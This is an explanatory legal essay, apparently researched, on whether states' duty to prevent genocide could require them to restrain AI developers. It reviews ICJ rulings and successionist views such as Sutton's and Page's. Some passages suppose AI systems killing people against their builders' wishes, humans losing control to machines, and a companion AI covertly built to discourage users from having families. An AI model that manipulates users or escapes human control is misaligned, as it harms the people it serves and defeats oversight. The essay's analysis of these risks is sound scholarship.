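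Foreign governments have more to lose from the far-reaching version than host states do. EJIL: Talk!'s *Holding a state responsible for genocide* (2026), a podcast episode on the judgment, discusses what the Court's approach to prevention means for third states, which have to weigh their own duty to prevent genocide elsewhere. A procedural rule currently gives them some protection. The Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of another state that has not consented to the proceedings. If failure to prevent requires an actual genocide, and the alleged perpetrator is a state that has not consented, that rule may block the claim. The rule would be less of an obstacle if the claimant had to show only a serious risk. In a claim about a private AI developer, the obstacle would usually not arise, because the alleged perpetrator is a company.

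### Why timing matters so much for an irreversible harm

A state that is breaking international law must stop, and the Court can order it to, but the Court cannot order a state to stop a breach that has not begun. Under the strict 2007 rule, the Court could order a host state to end its neglect only after someone had committed genocide or one of the related acts. In an ordinary genocide, such an order would come terribly late but could still help. Some of the group usually survive, other states are unharmed and able to sue, and the perpetrators may still be killing people whom an order could save.

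Human replacement removes all of this, because it leaves no claimant, no judge and nobody to compensate. So in the case where prevention matters most, a duty that a state can breach only through the event is close to no duty at all, unless an earlier offence such as conspiracy fills the gap. (Lesser disasters are different. If an AI system killed a large part of one ethnic group before engineers shut it down, the 2007 rule would work as it did for Srebrenica.)

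Even if a state could breach the duty as soon as there was a serious risk of genocide, a final judgment from the Court would probably come too late. The Gambia filed its case on 11 November 2019 and got its judgment seven years later, and Bosnia waited almost fourteen years. An AI company can build several generations of systems in that time.

Provisional measures are much faster. The Court issued its first order against Yugoslavia in less than three weeks, and one against Myanmar in 73 days. The Yugoslav order came 27 months before the Srebrenica massacre, the only genocide the Court later found in that war. The rule in paragraph 431 therefore does not prevent the Court from ordering a state to act before a genocide happens.

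But Bosnia and The Gambia could both point to people who had already been killed. Bosnia was in the middle of a war with mass killings, and The Gambia sued over attacks that had taken place two years before. A claim about an AI developer might concern a danger that had not yet killed anyone. To obtain provisional measures, the applicant must persuade the Court that the rights it asserts are at least plausible and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm to them. A host state would reply that, under the 2007 rule, it could not have violated anyone's rights yet. The duty to act already applies once the risk is serious, so the applicant would have an answer, but its position would be far simpler if it could say that the government's inaction was itself the breach.

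An order of this kind would also create obligations that do not depend on Article 14(3). In January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence, and in its 2026 judgment it found that Myanmar had violated that order, as IIMM noted. A state can break such an order on the day it receives it, for example by letting someone burn the files. If the Court had jurisdiction over a dispute about an AI developer, it could order the host state to secure the laboratory's records, or to keep a particular system switched off until the Court had ruled. A government that disobeyed would be in breach immediately, even if no one had been killed.

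Governments may object that this exposes them to rulings over dangers that never existed. The objection has some force, since forecasts about AI vary enormously. But due diligence depends on what a state knew or should have known at the time, so a government that had properly investigated a warning and found it baseless would have a good defence. A government that lost would face a declaration that it had breached the duty and an order to restrain the company. It would probably not owe compensation, because the harm would not have happened.

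## Which AI developers accept human replacement, and what have they said?

Whether a host state must restrain a developer depends partly on what developers have said and what they have the means to do. No one is publicly known to both want humanity to end and control an organisation that could build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Some eminent researchers accept or even welcome AI taking over from humans, but they do not run such organisations. The people who do mostly say that AI might kill everyone and that they are trying to prevent this. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is hard to classify because the public knows his view only from other people's accounts.

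Four attitudes are easy to confuse:

- wanting humans to end, or thinking that they ought to make way for AI
- welcoming AI successors while hoping that humans live on
- predicting that AI will replace humans whatever anyone does
- building AI while admitting that it might kill everyone

Some people hold more than one of these four views. All four differ from wanting AI to do all the work, which might be a bad goal but is compatible with people staying alive. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun in June 2026, cited Mechanize and Cluely as start-ups with slogans about replacing "all human labour".

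### People who think humans should make way

The evidence that anyone in AI wants humans to be replaced is second-hand. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who does not speak for the company, told the Wall Street Journal that AI researchers often talk about it at dinners and parties. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces long passages from the Journal essay that quotes him. He said these researchers think that a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI, and that humans should "get out of the way". Lanier thought that few people believe this but that those who do hold very influential positions. He did not name any of them.

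The argument for accepting human replacement starts from the claim that consciousness does not depend on what it runs on. If a digital mind can think and feel, its experiences matter as much as a person's, and preferring the person just for being human is a prejudice, which critics call speciesism. Digital minds might also develop a better kind of consciousness than humans have, in which case a universe full of them would be better than one that humans kept for themselves.

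It is reasonable to think that a conscious machine would matter morally, although nobody knows whether future AI systems will be conscious. But if humans and machines matter equally, that is a reason not to kill either. Arguing that humans should be replaced requires also assuming that superior minds may displace inferior ones, and hardly anyone accepts that principle when it is applied to humans. The essay called the principle a version of "might makes right".

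Lanier's account suggests that the view exists, but it would not help a government decide whom to restrain, and dinner conversation is poor evidence of what anyone intends to do.

### What Larry Page reportedly said

In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to the testimony in Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Page said that would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk called the idea insane, and Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI.

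Musk is far from a neutral witness. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reported that he told the story to explain why he had wanted OpenAI to be a nonprofit counterweight to Google, and that he was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. His own AI company competes with Google. He was also recalling a conversation from about eleven years earlier with a man who, he said, had refused to speak to him since Musk hired a top researcher away from Google. In his favour, he was under oath, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that he had often told the story before.

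The physicist Max Tegmark gave a separate account in the book *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark recalled Page making a "passionate" argument that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and that people should let the best minds win. (Slashdot dates this conversation to 2017, the year the book came out. Musk put his own exchange with Page in 2015, before OpenAI existed.)

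The essay's quotations from Tegmark don't mention AI wiping people out. Roytburg reports that Musk himself testified that Page had predicted a utopia. Perhaps Page thought that free digital minds would turn out well for everyone and gave a flippant answer to Musk's hypothetical question. Tegmark's and Musk's accounts are fairly good evidence that Page welcomed digital successors. The evidence that he would accept human extinction is much thinner, since it comes from Musk alone, and neither man claimed that Page wanted it. Page seems never to have given his own version in public.

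Page's view matters more than most because of his influence over Google, which builds Gemini, one of the leading families of AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), drawing on evidence from the trial, described Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, as controlling Google in 2015. Page stopped running Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2019, but he and Brin have long held a joint majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

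### People who welcome successors

Richard Sutton has been much more open than Page. A computer scientist based in Canada, he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for founding work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He explained his view in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life on planets, and now designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, so parents can produce intelligent children but cannot explain intelligence. People who design an intelligence would understand it and could improve it, and their designs could design others. Sutton thinks humans should be proud of starting this. He says people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as alien, and he encourages them to think positively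 about AIs.

He also told Patel that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". Taken at face value, this rules out killing anyone, but his answer for a Wall Street Journal essay was harder to reconcile with it. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he thought "it would be OK".

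Sutton therefore conditionally accepts human extinction, but does not wish for it or propose to cause it. He does not appear to have withdrawn any of this. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he called AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and said people should embrace it with courage and pride (Sutton, 2026). He also opposed centralised control based on fear or safety, which presumably includes some measures a host state might use to restrain a laboratory.

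Sutton's most persuasive argument compares AI to children. Parents accept that their children will outlive them and may surpass them, and no decent parent would want a button for switching off a child who misbehaved. Sutton thinks people should be similarly reluctant to insist on control over AI. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, because Nazis were human too, and people would worry about handing over power if they knew the next generation would be Nazis. The comparison also applies poorly to violence, since parents who expect their children to surpass them do not expect the children to kill them.

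Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google, reaches a similar position from thermodynamics. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress. Writing as beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he argued that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up more energy. Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a market economy organises many intelligent beings to do it on a larger scale. He concluded that the universe favours futures with more intelligence, and that people should help the process along instead of trying to direct it. Most of the available energy is outside the solar system, and he thought consciousness would have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars.

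According to the same notes, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not favour intelligence in bodies over intelligence in machines. Verdon compared the insistence on human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. He wrote that human civilisation would never have appeared if earlier species had been afraid of producing something different from themselves.

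The notes don't call for anyone's death, but they don't promise that humans will survive either. Their weakest point is the inference from what physics favours to what people should want. One reader objected by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor were right about what the universe wills, that would give the woman no reason to go without treatment.

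Verdon was still using cosmic language in 2024, when Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quoted his claim to be building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". His company, Extropic, is a hardware start-up. *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) judges that the movement he founded is now mostly dead and rarely mentioned on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. Verdon may still hold the same views.

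Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, campaigns for what he calls a "worthy successor". In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025), in Today's General Counsel, put attendance at about 100. According to a Wired article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella thinks advanced AI should aim at a mind so wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". His phrase describes who would be in charge but doesn't specify whether humans would survive.

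Some sympathy for this idea may exist among people who work on AI safety. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of them would endorse humanity's replacement by a sufficiently good AI. The claim rests on the writer's impression, not a survey. The essay also shows how replacement could happen without a massacre. It imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Nobody in the story dies violently, but the chimpanzees still disappear. (Preventing births is one of the acts listed in Article II, so a gentle ending is not automatically outside the Convention.)

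### People who call replacement inevitable

Sutton also makes a prediction, which one can assess without sharing his enthusiasm. He gave Patel four steps:

1. No government or organisation can settle on behalf of all humanity how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

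Sutton concluded that AI, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed today's humans. Patel agreed with all four steps of his argument but pointed out that they are compatible with very different futures, some good and some terrible.

Sutton's argument gives more support to the claim that humans will lose power than to the claim that they will die out. Even if the most intelligent beings come to hold most of the resources, it does not follow that everyone else dies, and Sutton does not claim that it does. The lack of a world government is also weaker support than it seems, because states have agreed on limits before without one. A duty to prevent genocide that binds each state separately is an attempt to set such limits. Still, governments would have to keep to them for a very long time, and Sutton may reasonably doubt that they would.

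The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber runs a laboratory that helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he predicts that the near future will centre on humans, with AI making their lives longer, healthier and easier. In the long run, he says, the most capable AIs will set their own goals and spread through the galaxy to places where humans cannot follow, because almost all matter and energy is in space. He compares this to the origin of life.

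Schmidhuber said in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* that "we are not going to stay the crown of creation," but he does not predict extinction. According to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026), his message in a talk in Croatia was that AI is not necessarily the end of humanity. A podcast description on VoiceRank says he expects superintelligent AIs to be fascinated by their own origins and therefore to want to protect life.

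In a 2017 interview with the consultancy BCG, Schmidhuber compared humans to ants. He argued that people are cleverer than ants but have no particular wish to kill them, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. The comparison is not very reassuring, because builders destroy anthills without a second thought, and the great apes, humanity's closest relatives, have fared much worse than ants. His optimism depends on AIs setting their own goals in a way that happens to leave humans alone. If he is wrong, he has made a mistaken forecast, which is very different from wishing to see people die.

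### People who build AI that they fear

The heads of the leading laboratories take a different public position. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* notes that most of the major figures in AI signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI also says that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, and Anthropic says it exists to help the world through the transition to powerful AI safely.

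None of this is compatible with wanting humans to go extinct, but it does show that these companies regard extinction as possible and continue developing AI anyway. Many of their staff seem uneasy about the pace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees had signed a statement asking the United States to help them pace AI progress.

Musk is the most open about fearing AI while building it. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and that the only way to prevent this was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit, Axios reported. SpaceX, which he runs, had recently bought xAI. The judge called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks.

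Musk does not expect humans to remain the main intelligence on Earth either, and has said they will become a "microscopic minority" of it (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence*, 2026). But he wants them to survive. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that his companies could save humanity, which may be the only intelligent life in the universe (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, 2026). He has also said that AI will "most likely" be good for mankind (Fortune, 2025).

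The usual defence of building something so dangerous is that someone will build it anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it first. Researchers can also learn how to make the strongest systems safe only by working with them, and refusing to build a system that could cure diseases and make everyone richer would mean giving up those benefits. This is a serious defence, but every competitor can use it, including those the others consider careless. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with AI, and Musk now runs a competing company because he does not trust OpenAI. Each decision may have seemed sensible to the person who made it, but together these decisions have led people who say they are afraid of the technology to race to build it.

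### Who has the means

Sun argued in the interview with Qureshi that very few people have the technical ability to build frontier AI, so their personal beliefs could shape decisions that affect a whole civilisation. Building a frontier system also takes a great deal of computing power and money. Sutton has the technical ability and is chief scientific adviser at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. He also holds a publicly supported research chair, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025), but neither post puts him in charge of a frontier laboratory.

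Schmidhuber is somewhat closer to large resources. In *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, Tian (2024) described him as scientific director of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and head of the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. He was also involved with several AI companies.

| Person | Role | Host state | Position | Controls a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
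| Richard Sutton | Researcher | Canada | Welcomes succession and calls it inevitable; would accept extinction on a condition | No |
| Guillaume Verdon | Founder of Extropic | United States | Welcomes non-biological successors | No |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Researcher | Switzerland, Saudi Arabia | Predicts that AI will surpass humans, who live on | No |
| Daniel Faggella | Entrepreneur and commentator | United States | Wants a "worthy successor" to take charge | No |
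| Larry Page | Co-founder of Google | United States | Welcomes digital life, by others' accounts; would accept extinction, by Musk's | Jointly with Brin, through votes |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX, which owns xAI | United States | Fears extinction and builds AI | Yes |
| Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | United States, United Kingdom | Warn of extinction and build AI | They run one each |

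All the host states in the table are parties to the Genocide Convention.

No one is therefore known to both want humanity to end and have the means to build frontier AI. At most one person with those means, Page, is known to accept extinction, and only if Musk's recollection is accurate and Page still thinks the same. These counts rely on public statements, and anyone who wanted humanity to end would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The statements also come mainly from North America and Europe, although Chinese companies build strong models too.

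The number of developers who accept human replacement could rise. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build AI feel a tension between their work and its dangers, which grows as powerful AI gets closer. Most of them relieve it by deciding that the risk is low or that the right people are in charge. Believing that AI deserves to inherit the world would also relieve it, because builders could then see themselves as heroes whether or not humans survive. This conjecture about psychology does not show that the belief is false, but it gives governments a reason to keep checking what the leaders of these laboratories believe.

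## Would the replacement of humanity count as genocide?

The replacement of humanity, in most of the forms that AI developers discuss, would probably not count as genocide. A state's duty to prevent genocide begins only when there is a serious risk of genocide, and the definition in Article II of the Genocide Convention protects particular national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. A plan to kill every human being fits that definition poorly, although there is a respectable argument that it still qualifies. A plan to use AI to destroy one of these groups would clearly fit.

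Genocide requires a protected group, one of the five acts in Article II, and the specific intent to destroy the group. In the Myanmar judgment, the International Court of Justice took three paragraphs to establish that the Rohingya are a protected group, 62 to address the acts, and 96 to address the intent. With human replacement, the group would probably be the hardest element to establish.

### Humanity and the list of protected groups

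Humanity is not on the list of protected groups in Article II, and the drafting history makes it hard for a court to add it. In 1946 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that described the victims of genocide as "racial, religious, political and other groups". When states negotiated the treaty, they took out political groups and did not keep the words "and other". A court that read humanity into the list would restore the kind of open category that the drafters left out.

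One judgment could support treating humanity as a protected group. In 1998, in the trial of the former mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu, the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda concluded that the drafters of the Genocide Convention had wanted to protect any stable group that people join by birth and cannot easily leave. The human species clearly fits that description. But later judgments have mostly kept to the four kinds of group listed in the Convention, and the Akayesu judges were surely thinking of groups within humanity.

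A better argument leaves the list alone. Practically everyone alive belongs to some national or ethnic group, so a person who killed everyone would destroy every such group on Earth. Anyone who intends the whole, the argument goes, must also intend the parts. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave this some support in the case of Milomir Stakić, where the judges held that if a perpetrator attacks several groups, a court must test the elements of genocide for each one separately. A court could therefore take the Japanese, say, and ask whether the developer meant to destroy them. The answer would be yes, down to the last person. It would also be odd for the law to call it genocide when someone exterminates one people but not when someone exterminates all of them. (In 2007 the Court relied on a similar paradox when it held that states must not commit genocide themselves.)

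The reply is that the perpetrator of a genocide must intend to destroy the group "as such". In 2004, in the case of the former minister Eliézer Niyitegeka, the appeal judges of the Rwanda tribunal explained that these words separate genocide from mass murder. In a genocide, the perpetrator chooses the victims because of their nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. A developer who wanted to be rid of humans would kill Japanese people because they were human, regardless of their nationality.

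The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of well over a million people in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979, most of them from the country's Khmer majority. In 2018 a UN-backed court convicted surviving leaders of genocide, but only against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. It treated the killing of other Cambodians as crimes against humanity.

The reply is probably right under current law. The paradox is less persuasive than it looks, because the Convention has always left out some of the worst things that people do to each other. Still, "as such" could also be read to require only that the perpetrator wants the group itself gone, whatever the reason. Somebody who wants no humans left would meet that test, because they also want no nations left. No court has had to decide this, and judges who faced a real threat of extinction might well prefer the broader reading because it would let them act.

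### From killing to a slow decline

If someone built or released an AI system to kill people and it did so, that person would have killed them, much as a poisoner kills with poison. Having the required permits would not protect the developer. Myanmar had argued that a killing counts under Article II only if it is unlawful, as the legal scholar Adil Haque recorded in Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited*. In the second part of EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), Marko Milanovic explained that the Court disagreed and that a killing can be an act of genocide even if it complies with the laws of war. A court would presumably take the same view of a killing that complied with a country's AI regulations.

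People could also die without direct violence. Suppose that companies run by AI bought up farmland, water and electricity until most people could not afford to live. Article II covers conditions of life "calculated to bring about" a group's physical destruction, which seems the closest match. But it applies only if someone planned the conditions for that purpose, and the claim is hard to prove. The Gambia made it against Myanmar and failed. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports that the Court did not find enough evidence that the restrictions on food and essential services would have physically destroyed the group.

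The Court did find that Myanmar's forces had committed the other three acts The Gambia alleged: killing Rohingya, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. deHahn lists the killing of infants and official attempts to restrict births among the evidence for the last. As Mark Kersten stressed in Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026), genocide does not have to be lethal. So a gentle form of human replacement, in which AI systems sterilised everyone and then looked after them until they died of old age, would involve one of the listed acts.

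It would not be genocide if people voluntarily stopped having children, perhaps because they preferred the company of AI or decided that machines made better heirs, and the population dwindled over several centuries. This would be true even if an AI developer welcomed the outcome. Article II's provision on preventing births requires "imposing" measures, and nobody would have imposed any. Persuading adults to have fewer children is not genocide, even if the person persuading them hopes they will have none.

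Deception can make it harder to tell whether a company is imposing a measure. A company that secretly put a sterilising drug in the water plainly would be. It is much less clear that a company would be imposing a measure if it sold an AI companion secretly designed to keep users from starting families, because the users would still be making choices, though manipulated ones.

Loss of human control to machines, without loss of life, would not count as genocide. The Court held in 2007 that the Convention covers only the physical or biological destruction of a group. Somebody who wanted to keep humans alive but powerless would not intend that destruction, even if people living under the rule of machines might well suffer what the Court, in describing the harm to the Rohingya, called a "grave and long-term disadvantage" to their ability to lead a normal life.

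### Wanting, foreseeing and gambling

A perpetrator of genocide must intend the act itself, such as killing, and must also intend to destroy the group. Imagine three founders of AI companies:

- One wants humans gone and builds a system to kill them.
- One wants to create a superior mind, is practically certain that it will kill everyone, and builds it anyway.
- One thinks there is a one in ten chance that everyone will die, hopes that they won't, and builds it anyway.

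All three might have the intent needed for killing. Haque argued in Just Security that international criminal tribunals have understood this intent to cover a person who aims to cause death and a person who knows that death will follow in the ordinary course of events. It also covers a person who consciously disregards a serious risk of death, if that shows extreme indifference to human life. Whether the founder who gambles is that indifferent is debatable, especially if the company spends heavily on safety.

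The intent to destroy the group is a much narrower requirement. In 2007 the International Court of Justice cited the International Law Commission's explanation that a general awareness of the probable consequences for the victims is not enough. Courts have generally looked for purpose, meaning that the perpetrator must be trying to destroy the group.

The founder who wants humans gone has such a purpose, at least towards humanity as a whole. Destruction does not have to be the ultimate goal. In Just Security's *Proving Genocide*, Haque used the term "instrumental intent" for cases in which a state destroys part of a group as a means to something else. The Bosnian Serb forces, for example, destroyed the Muslim community of Srebrenica partly to create a viable Serb state, and the Court still found that they had genocidal intent. So it would be no defence that humans had to die only so that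 better minds could use their energy and land. Nor would regret be a defence, since Haque pointed out that officials may describe the harm as a lesser evil and still intend it.

One way to tell whether the deaths are a means or a side effect is to ask whether the plan would have failed if everyone had survived. The plan of the founder who only foresees the deaths would still have succeeded, because the superior mind would exist. On the usual reading, this founder lacks specific intent, however certain the deaths are.

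Some scholars think this lets too many people off. Alexander Greenawalt argued in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent* (1999) that a person who commits the listed acts while understanding what they will do to the group's survival should count as a perpetrator of genocide, even without wanting that result. On this view, a founder who foresees everyone's death has the necessary state of mind, and only the problem of the group remains. The German criminal lawyer Kai Ambos took a middle position in *What Does "Intent to Destroy" in Genocide Mean?* (2009). He would require purpose for leaders but accept knowledge for subordinates who take part in a genocidal campaign. The knowledge standard would not apply to a founder, who is a leader, but it could cover an engineer who knew that the founder meant to destroy a people and helped anyway. The Court has not adopted either view.

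The founder who gambles lacks specific intent on every one of these readings, and this is the description that comes closest to the heads of the leading laboratories, who warn of extinction and build AI regardless. A one in ten chance that everyone dies by accident is an enormous danger, but it is not a one in ten chance of genocide. In none of the bad outcomes does anyone mean to destroy a group. (The odds can change the category. A founder who privately put the chance of extinction at 99 per cent would be foreseeing it, whatever he or she said about hope.)

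An AI system might also attack people against the wishes of everyone who built it. The drafters of the Convention had human perpetrators in mind. Whether or not a machine can intend anything, a court would almost certainly look for a person with the specific intent, and there would be none. The Convention therefore does not cover the disaster that many AI safety researchers fear most.

### The 2026 ruling on intent and its critics

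Few people announce that they want to destroy a group, so courts usually have to infer intent from what the perpetrators did. The Court does this only when intent is the "only reasonable inference" from the evidence. This test is demanding, and Martin (2026) noted in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that Croatia did not meet it at all in its own case against Serbia. Martin also warned that debates about the standard tend to mix up three issues: how certain the judges must be, when they may infer intent from conduct, and whether intent means purpose or knowledge. The dispute over the Myanmar judgment is mainly about how the judges applied the rule on inference.

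Myanmar's lawyers based their defence on that rule. They accepted that a state can want both to destroy a group and to defeat insurgents. But they argued that the Court could not infer genocidal intent if the wish to defeat insurgents was, by itself, a reasonable explanation for soldiers' conduct towards the Rohingya.

This logic is sound, and its conclusion depends on whether the innocent explanation accounts for the evidence. Nine judges thought it did not. They pointed to official discrimination and hate speech, soldiers who burned Rohingya villages and left neighbouring ones untouched, sexual violence, the killing of babies and other attacks on children, and how large and systematic the operation was. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* quotes their finding that many features were "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". The majority also rejected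 the argument that Myanmar would have killed more people if it had wanted to destroy the group.

Six judges thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the same facts. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, observed that both sides agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. They disagreed about what the evidence allowed them to infer. Klamberg thought that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. Forced displacement, for instance, may not exclude it, because an army can kill part of a people to make the rest flee.

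The dissenters also complained that the majority's looser handling of the evidence made genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing. Milanovic partly agreed, writing on EJIL: Talk! that the Court's overall assessment of the evidence was "substantially more flexible than it was in the past", but he considered the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026) were more critical, arguing in *A Landmark Judgment That Unsettles the Law of Genocide* that the new approach blurs the lines between ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity and genocide without necessarily strengthening the Convention's protections.

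The sources of evidence may explain part of the difference. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the Court could rely on the judgments of a criminal tribunal and had good reason to stay consistent with them. For Myanmar, it relied mainly on UN investigators. One UN team used a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the Court's own. EJIL: Talk! reports that the judges treated the team's findings with some caution but considered its methods rigorous.

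Greater flexibility in inferring intent would do little to support a claim about an AI developer. The majority inferred intent from a pattern of violence, and a company that has not hurt anyone has produced no such pattern. People might build a very powerful AI system out of greed, curiosity, national rivalry or a wish to cure diseases, so no reasonable judge could say that a plan to destroy a people was the only explanation. The proof would have to come from the founder's own words or documents, the kind of direct evidence that Kersten called a "smoking gun" and that courts seldom have. Even a statement that AI deserves to inherit the world would not by itself prove that the founder planned to kill the people living in it.

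The ruling on mixed motives is more useful, because under it a founder who planned to destroy a people could not defend himself by showing that he also wanted to get rich. Opinio Juris' *Genocidal Intent in Armed Conflict* (2025) had made the same point about war, arguing that if military goals ruled out genocidal intent, the ban on genocide in wartime would mean nothing.

The inference test also matters less for prevention than for punishment. The Court uses it to decide whether a genocide took place, but a government must act once it has reasonable grounds to suspect specific intent. Milanovic called the duty to prevent the Myanmar judgment's "one clear departure" from the Court's earlier case law, which fits Pavlopoulos's reading that a serious risk can now be enough for a breach. But the risk must be one of genocide, so a claimant who has to prove less about intent must still identify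 a protected group.

### AI against one people

None of these difficulties arises if someone means to use AI to destroy a listed group. Article II does not specify weapons or methods. It would cover a cult that used an AI model to design a disease against one ethnic group, or a militia that sent drones to hunt people by their faces or language. It would also cover officials who used an automated system to withhold food from a religious minority in order to starve it.

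The danger can fall far short of total destruction. deHahn reports that the Court put the share of Myanmar's Rohingya killed by the security forces at 1.2 per cent, and Kersten quotes the Court's statement that "there is no requirement of a minimum number of victims". The perpetrator must intend to destroy at least a substantial part of the group, but need not succeed.

In such a case, the person with genocidal intent would more likely be a customer than a developer. The duty would still apply, because the host state must also restrain private people who misuse a company's system. The best way to stop them may be through the developer, for example if the company can cut off their access.

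Suppose a founder planned to replace humanity by killing everyone, and decided to start with the population of one country because its government was the most likely to interfere. The founder would be singling out a national group and trying to destroy it as a means to a larger end. On Haque's account of instrumental intent, that is genocide, and the host state could not defend itself by arguing that the founder intended to kill everyone else later.

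The table shows how the definition applies to each of these cases. "Met" means a serious risk of the event would trigger the duty to prevent.

| Case | Protected group | Act | Specific intent | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to try to destroy one listed group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| A founder plans to kill everyone, beginning with one nation singled out as a target | Yes, that nation | Yes | Yes, as a means | Met |
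| A founder wants all humans killed, with no interest in their nationality or religion | Doubtful because of "as such" | Yes | Towards humanity; doubtful towards each group | Arguable, but probably fails |
| A founder wants to sterilise all humans against their will | Doubtful because of "as such" | Yes, preventing births | Towards humanity; doubtful towards each group | Arguable, but probably fails |
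| A founder is practically certain that AI will kill everyone and proceeds | Doubtful because of "as such" | Yes | Only if knowledge is enough | Fails on the usual reading |
| A founder gambles with everyone's lives and hopes for the best | Doubtful because of "as such" | Possibly | No | Fails |
| AI kills people although no human wanted it to | Depends on the victims | No human perpetrator | No | Fails |
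| People freely choose to have fewer children until humanity dies out | Doubtful because of "as such" | No | Irrelevant without an act | Fails |
| Humans lose control over AI but live on, as its makers intended | Doubtful because of "as such" | Possibly serious harm | No, because nobody aims at physical or biological destruction | Fails |

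## What would count as knowing of a serious risk?

A plan to use AI to wipe out one people would fit the definition of genocide, but a government has to act on it only if the plan poses a serious risk and the government knows, or should know, of that risk. The Court stated both conditions in one sentence of its 2007 judgment and defined neither. If Pavlopoulos is right that a serious risk can now be enough for a breach, a state could lose a case over the meaning of "serious risk".

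Governments have had many warnings that AI might kill everyone. Most of these warnings concern accidents, but the Genocide Convention is about people who kill on purpose.

### How likely the danger must be

The International Court of Justice has used several terms for this risk. In 2007 it wrote of a "serious risk" in paragraph 431 and a "serious danger" in paragraph 432. In its order of April 1993, which Forlati quotes, it wrote of a "grave risk". Nothing suggests that the judges meant different things by these phrases.

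A state does not have to be certain that genocide will happen. The Court accepted that Belgrade had no information showing that genocide at Srebrenica was certain. It also accepted that nobody could have been sure of the scale of the killing in advance, though it thought Belgrade could at least have guessed it. A bare possibility cannot be enough, because genocide is always possible somewhere and every state would then always have a duty to act.

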